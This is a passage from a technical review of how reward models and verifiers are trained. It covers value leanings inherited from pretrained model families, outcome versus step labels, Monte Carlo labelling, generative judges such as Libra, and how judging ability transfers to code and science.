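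They also searched for the words that best distinguish the two families. If *p* is a word's probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p)$$

The first factor is there to remove noise. A meaningless token with a probability of 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁹ under Llama has a large log-ratio, but the weighting reduces its score to almost nothing because either model would almost never write it. When the two small instruct models were compared on "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" was close to the bottom. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 instruct models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

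Preference training reduced the gap but did not reliably remove it. The team trained its own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma instruct checkpoints, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about constant. On samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, the gap shrank as the amount of data increased, and the two families came close together only at about 100,000 comparisons.

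That figure is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one. Its gap with the other two had not closed after 100,000 comparisons and seemed to widen during the Skywork training.

The gap was also striking in the public GRM reward models, which Yang and colleagues trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues suggest that GRM's text loss may have preserved the leanings, but they did not test this by training ordinary reward models on the same data.

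A reward model initialised from a base model therefore still inherits values from pretraining, though it avoids any that post-training adds. The exact size of this inherited leaning is unknown, because every reward model that Christian and colleagues trained started from an instruct checkpoint.

The study measures how families differ, so it can't show which is closer to what people want, or what a neutral ranking of "freedom" and "love" would be. Most of its evidence comes from one-word answers. Earlier work by the same team found similar patterns in longer answers, but the effect on a policy's ordinary writing could be smaller.

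A shared lineage could strengthen these leanings in the policy, because RLHF can turn small score gaps into large changes in the odds. Suppose a policy's initial odds of giving an agency answer rather than a communion answer are 2 to 1. With *β* at 0.05, a reward model that scores the agency answer 0.05 points higher would raise the ideal policy's odds to 5.4 to 1. One that scores it 0.05 points lower would reduce them to about 3 to 4. A reward model from another family might therefore offset some of the policy's leanings, but it would also add its own. No published experiment has measured either the strengthening or the offsetting in a trained policy.

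## Verifiers, where correctness replaces preference

Verifiers are trained on labels that record whether an answer is correct, which changes the criteria for choosing a starting checkpoint. Preference tuning teaches a model what people like, but a verifier must reject a wrong proof even when people find it persuasive. Skill in the subject and generalisation to new problems should therefore matter most. Any capability lost to alignment tuning (the "alignment tax") should also matter more than it does in chat, because a verifier benefits less from that tuning.

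Published designs fit this expectation only partly. Two influential early verifiers were initialised from pretrained models, one of which had extra training on mathematics. Several recent ones started from instruct checkpoints or from models trained to reason at length. The choice of starting model depends largely on whether the verifier outputs a number or writes out an argument before its verdict.

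### Labels for answers and labels for steps

A problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) can illustrate the two kinds of label. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The numerator is 14. Suppose a model writes this (invented) solution:

| Step | Text | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator *x*, so the denominator is 3*x* − 7. | Correct |
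| 2 | *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, so 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7). | Correct |
| 3 | So 5*x* = 6*x* − 7. | Wrong |
| 4 | So *x* = 7. | None |

An outcome label applies to the whole solution. Here the label is "wrong", and an outcome verifier has to infer where the mistake is. The step labels show that it is in step 3. Step 4 has no label because Lightman and colleagues trained only on labels up to the first wrong step.

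Outcome labels are easy to produce, because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key, but they can be misleading. If the model had made a second slip and written *x* = 14 in step 4, the outcome label would be "correct" despite two errors in the working.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained their outcome verifier to make a prediction *v_t* after every token of the solution. If *z* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

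$$L_{outcome} = \sum_t (v_t - z)^2$$

A process verifier predicts a label *ℓ_i* after each step *s_i*. With *k* as the first wrong step, or the last step if all are correct, the loss is

$$L_{process} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p(\ell_i \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_i)$$

Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a single bad step can give a solution a low score. Four steps at 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.98 give a score of 0.89. If the third falls to 0.10, the score drops to 0.09.

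Human step labels are expensive, so many builders estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling. A model completes the solution several times from each step, and the label depends on how many attempts reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight attempts. Their "hard" label counts a step as correct if any attempt succeeds, while their "soft" label is the share that succeed. If step 3 contains an error but one of the eight attempts corrects it and reaches the right answer, the hard label is "correct" and the soft label is 0.125. Zhang and colleagues object that this method measures the chance of eventual success rather than whether the step is correct.

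### Early verifiers built on pretrained models

Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They fine-tuned a generator for two passes over about 7,500 problems with human-written solutions. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and they trained a verifier for one pass on those solutions and their outcome labels. When the verifier chose the best of 100 solutions, the 6-billion-parameter models slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote only one.

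Cobbe and colleagues made a rare comparison of starting checkpoints for a verifier. They initialised verifiers from either the pretrained model or the generator fine-tuned on the task. Starting from the generator worked slightly better, though they give no figures. They suspect that a verifier scores solutions better if its initial weights already model the text the generator produces.

This compares a pretrained model with one that has had supervised training in the subject, and neither has had preference tuning. The gap may understate the value of that training because the verifiers kept their language-modelling loss and continued to learn from the human-written solutions, in equal proportion to the labelled ones. A verifier started from the pretrained model would therefore have learned from much of the same text. The team found that keeping this loss always helped, as Yang and colleagues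 later found with GRM.

A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which weakens the expectation that subject skill matters most. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that their verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the working. Those cues may have been enough for school arithmetic in 2021, but choosing among more solutions exposed their limits. The 6-billion-parameter verifier's results improved up to 400 solutions and then declined, an early case of over-optimisation.

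Lightman and colleagues worked on harder competition problems in 2023. They started from the GPT-4 base model and trained it further on MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens containing problems with solutions, discussions of mathematics and synthetic data. Another 500 million or so of its tokens were about grading critiques, so the model had some practice at judging before it saw any step labels.

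People then labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The verifier learned to predict each label as a single token through the language model's output layer. It had little need for earlier training in following instructions, because it had only one token to write per label and many labels to learn from.

Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, this verifier chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than an outcome verifier or a majority vote among the final answers. The two verifiers had different training data, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. Step labels produced better verifiers than outcome labels at every amount of data. The smaller models used a version of MathMix without the critique data, so the advantage of step labels did not depend on that data.

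These experiments show that a base model with mathematical training can become a strong verifier. The team varied the labels but kept the checkpoint fixed, so it is unknown whether GPT-4 after RLHF would have done better or worse. MathMix improved the models' mathematical reasoning, but its separate effect on verification is also unknown.

### Instruct checkpoints and the quality of labels

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, instead initialised their process verifiers from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which already had mathematical and instruction training. They replaced its output layer with a scalar head. Models from the same series had written the solutions in the verifiers' training data, and the 7-billion-parameter version also wrote the test solutions. Their choice therefore resembles that of Cobbe and colleagues, who started their verifier from the generator.

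The team trained 7-billion-parameter verifiers from this checkpoint on labels from different sources. Best-of-8 is the average share of problems solved when the verifier picks among eight solutions. ProcessBench asks for the first wrong step, or for a verdict that there is none, and combines the accuracy *a* on flawed solutions with the accuracy *b* on sound ones as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*):

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench, average | School maths | Olympiad maths |
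|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public dataset | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 13.7 |
| Monte Carlo, Alibaba's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.4 |
| Prompted 72B language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 39.4 |
| People (from Lightman and colleagues) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 50.7 |

The verifier trained on human labels generalised best to olympiad problems, although it used the least data and its labels covered only one dataset of competition problems. The verifier trained from the same checkpoint on Alibaba's Monte Carlo labels did best on school maths but accepted only 41% of the sound olympiad solutions.

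None of these verifiers beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. Best-of-8 also ranked the label sources almost in reverse. Zhang and colleagues explain that the generator sometimes reaches the right answer through flawed steps. Best-of-8 penalises a verifier for correctly rejecting such a solution. A builder who compared starting checkpoints by best-of-*n* alone could therefore pick the one that produces the more lenient verifier.

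To fix this, the team kept only the solutions for which Monte Carlo sampling and the prompted language model agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting verifier roughly matched the one trained on all the language model's labels.

With the checkpoint fixed, the average on ProcessBench ranged from 28.9 to 56.5. Someone who already has a capable maths checkpoint may well gain more from better labels than from another checkpoint. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) also focuses on labels. It compares three kinds of step label and deliberately starts all three verifiers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

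### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A generative verifier writes out its analysis, so it can redo a calculation before giving a verdict, whereas a scalar verifier has to produce its score in one pass through the network. The disadvantage is that a generative verifier has to follow instructions. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked their judges to solve the problem first, compare the given solution with their own, apply a five-level correctness scale and print the score in an exact format that a program could read.

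Given such a request, a base model might continue the problem, write another solution or stop without a verdict. Even instruct models can fail at this. On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 27.9% with this prompt and 50.9% with another. Giving every solution the same verdict would have scored 50%, so the 27.9% score probably reflects many verdicts that the program could not use.

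Some developers therefore explicitly teach the model to judge first. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a model that solves problems and judges individual steps. Its developers first fine-tuned it on examples of both tasks. For the judging examples, they used explanations written by OpenAI's o1 and kept only those whose verdicts agreed with a separate process verifier.

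Reinforcement learning can then improve the verdicts, because a program can check them against known labels. Zhou and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, used the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict is right}] - \max\left(\frac{\text{length} - 16{,}384}{16{,}384},\; 0\right)$$

with length in tokens. A right verdict after 24,576 tokens earns 0.5. The training algorithm compares eight responses to each prompt. If all eight judgments end without a readable verdict, they all earn nothing for correctness and the model learns nothing about judging from that prompt. This is the practical reason to teach the format beforehand.

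Training on outcomes may also teach a generative verifier to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that judgments that check each step accurately are more likely to reach the right verdict, so rewarding correct verdicts also strengthens step-checking. If that holds widely, a builder can get some of the benefit of step labels without collecting them, provided the starting checkpoint already checks steps some of the time.

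### Libra's two starting points

Zhou and colleagues compared starting points for a judge by running reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B directly and on a version that had first been through SFT. They tested the results on Libra Bench, which has 3,740 solutions to 204 hard maths problems. Five reasoning models wrote the solutions, half of them correct. The table adds two public reasoning models built on the same pretrained weights, which the team only prompted to judge:

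| Model built on Qwen2.5-32B | Training as a judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Reinforcement learning | 68.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None, prompted | 73.7 |
| Libra SFT checkpoint | SFT | about 77 |
| QwQ-32B | None, prompted | 77.5 |
| Libra SFT checkpoint | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 81.7 |

The judge from the pretrained model ended 12.8 points lower. Both reinforcement-learning runs improved steadily and levelled off after about 400 to 500 steps, so a longer run of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. The judge from the pretrained model still roughly matched GPT-4.1, a strong general model from OpenAI, which scored 69.1. A base model can therefore learn to judge in writing through reinforcement learning alone.

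For the pretrained model's run, the team also removed the KL penalty and changed the prompt to encourage longer reasoning. The penalty in the other run was only 0.001, so it seems unlikely to explain much of the 12.8-point difference. The prompt may explain more, because another reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, scored 78.1 with one prompt and 71.8 with another.

This result provides little evidence about preference tuning, because the advantage came from imitating a strong reasoner, with no judge of style or helpfulness involved. The SFT stage used about 39,000 worked judgments and 187,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems. The team took these from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept only examples that reached the right verdict or answer.

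The two prompted models' results suggest that reasoning matters more than training to judge. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Zhou and colleagues gave it no judge training, yet it beat the pretrained model they had trained to judge for hundreds of steps. It also beat every scalar reward model in the comparison, including two 72-billion-parameter models built for mathematics, which scored 65.7 and 66.6. The scalar models had an advantage, because Zhou and colleagues set each one's cut-off between correct and incorrect to maximise its accuracy.

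The best judge still accepted 25% of the wrong solutions and rejected 11% of the correct ones. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 33% of the wrong ones. Such judges would often reward a policy for wrong solutions during training. Even so, in tests with DPO, policies generally improved more when more accurate judges labelled their answers. With the best Libra judge, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 39.2% to 43.3% without any reference answers.

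### Separating domain training from preference tuning

A controlled experiment would train verifiers in the same way on the same labels, starting from four versions of one model: the base model, the base model after mathematical training, a preference-tuned version and a reasoning version. Each available comparison also changes something else, but together they provide more evidence about domain training than about preference tuning.

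Libra tests domain training fairly directly. When Zhou and colleagues added worked solutions to the SFT data for judging, accuracy on Libra Bench rose from 76.2 to 77.1, which they take as evidence that better solvers make better judges. The rise agrees with the small gain that Cobbe and colleagues found, but 0.9 points on 3,740 solutions could be chance. The maths scores on *RewardBench 2* support the same conclusion more strongly, since the choice of model family mattered more there than the stage of post-training.

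Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, trained process verifiers from both an instruct and a base checkpoint. Their method uses no step labels. The verifier learns to score solutions by a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, above the policy's failed attempts, and the policy trains on the verifier's scores together with a reward for correct answers. Each verifier started from the same checkpoint as its policy. The table shows average results with and without the verifier:

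| Starting checkpoint | Maths, without | Maths, with | Code, without | Code, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.7 | 33.5 | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 39.8 |

The base checkpoint worked at least as well as the instruct one, but the two differ in size and generation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training stage. The maths gains also shrank to 0.7 and 1.2 points when the team averaged 16 sampled answers per question instead of using one. Size had a clearer effect. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier reduced the maths average from 41.6 to 38.7.

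A verifier that writes out its reasoning trains much as a policy does, so evidence from policies is relevant to it. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for teaching school mathematics in China, tried 150 steps of reinforcement learning from base, instruct and reasoning versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It chose the reasoning version, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It also found that results were related to the entropy of the initial model's outputs. One candidate had been through DPO and had lower entropy than the instruct model it came from.

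Preference tuning could harm a generative verifier by making its analyses less varied. If the checkpoint nearly always analyses a solution in the same way, its eight judgments will tend to agree, leaving few differences for reinforcement learning to use. A scalar verifier avoids this problem because it writes no analysis. None of these studies measured the effect in a verifier, and DPO with a term to preserve entropy might not cause it.

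A checkpoint with strong mathematical training is a sensible start for a scalar verifier, whether or not it has had instruction training. A generative verifier should start from a model that has learned to reason at length, and the Libra results give good reason to teach this before reinforcement learning. Neither kind of verifier requires preference tuning.

### Code, science and open-ended tasks

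Lightman and colleagues tested their verifiers on 234 questions from recent exams, which they could be confident GPT-4 had not seen in pretraining. Each verifier chose among 100 solutions:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome verifier | Process verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
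| Competition maths | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

The process verifier was trained only on step labels for mathematics, yet it beat the majority vote in chemistry and physics. The outcome verifier did worse than the vote in both sciences. The process verifier's result is encouraging but weak evidence, because it won by only five questions in chemistry and two in physics. School chemistry and physics also involve a lot of calculation, so they are close to mathematics.

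Libra gives a broader view. Zhou and colleagues trained one judge for mathematical reasoning and a second with added general data and human preferences. They tested both on the pairs that Frick and colleagues had assembled, where guessing scores 50%. InternLM2 is a scalar reward model with 20 billion parameters:

| Test | Libra, maths | Libra, general | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | InternLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
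| Maths | 92.8 | 96.3 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| General knowledge | 82.7 | 86.1 | 81.0 | 68.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 67.5 | 71.1 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| Code | 70.2 | 67.4 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| Instruction following | 62.6 | 65.6 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Human votes | 63.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 | 61.0 |

The maths judge transferred well to code and fairly well to science. It performed about as well as InternLM2 on checkable instructions and worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on human votes. The ability to find reasoning errors seems to transfer to other tasks with right answers, but much less to detecting broken formatting rules or predicting what people like. The general judge's extra training included pairs, which the maths judge was never trained on, so some of the general judge's lead may come from training on that format.

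Labels for these other tasks are also harder to produce. For instructions that a program can check, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* reuses the Monte Carlo method. A model completes each partial answer eight times, and a checker tests whether the finished answers comply. For agents, which take a series of actions, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so builders have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. This estimate has the same weakness Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics, where a wrong step can look right because a capable model recovered from it.

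The same paper proposes replacing learned verifiers, where possible, with a program that checks each step against a declared specification. Such a program needs no starting checkpoint, but many tasks have no such specification. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that over-optimisation remains a risk with learned verifiers, both scalar and generative.

Rubrics for open-ended tasks mix correctness with preference. A rubric for medical advice might require the answer to name a drug interaction, which is nearly as easy to check as a sum, and to explain it kindly, which is a matter of taste. The Libra results suggest that a reasoning checkpoint would help with the first requirement, while the second would still need human comparisons. This is an extrapolation, because Zhou and colleagues reduced the judges' five-level scores to "correct" or "incorrect", so their benchmark doesn't test a judge that has to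 weigh several separate requirements.
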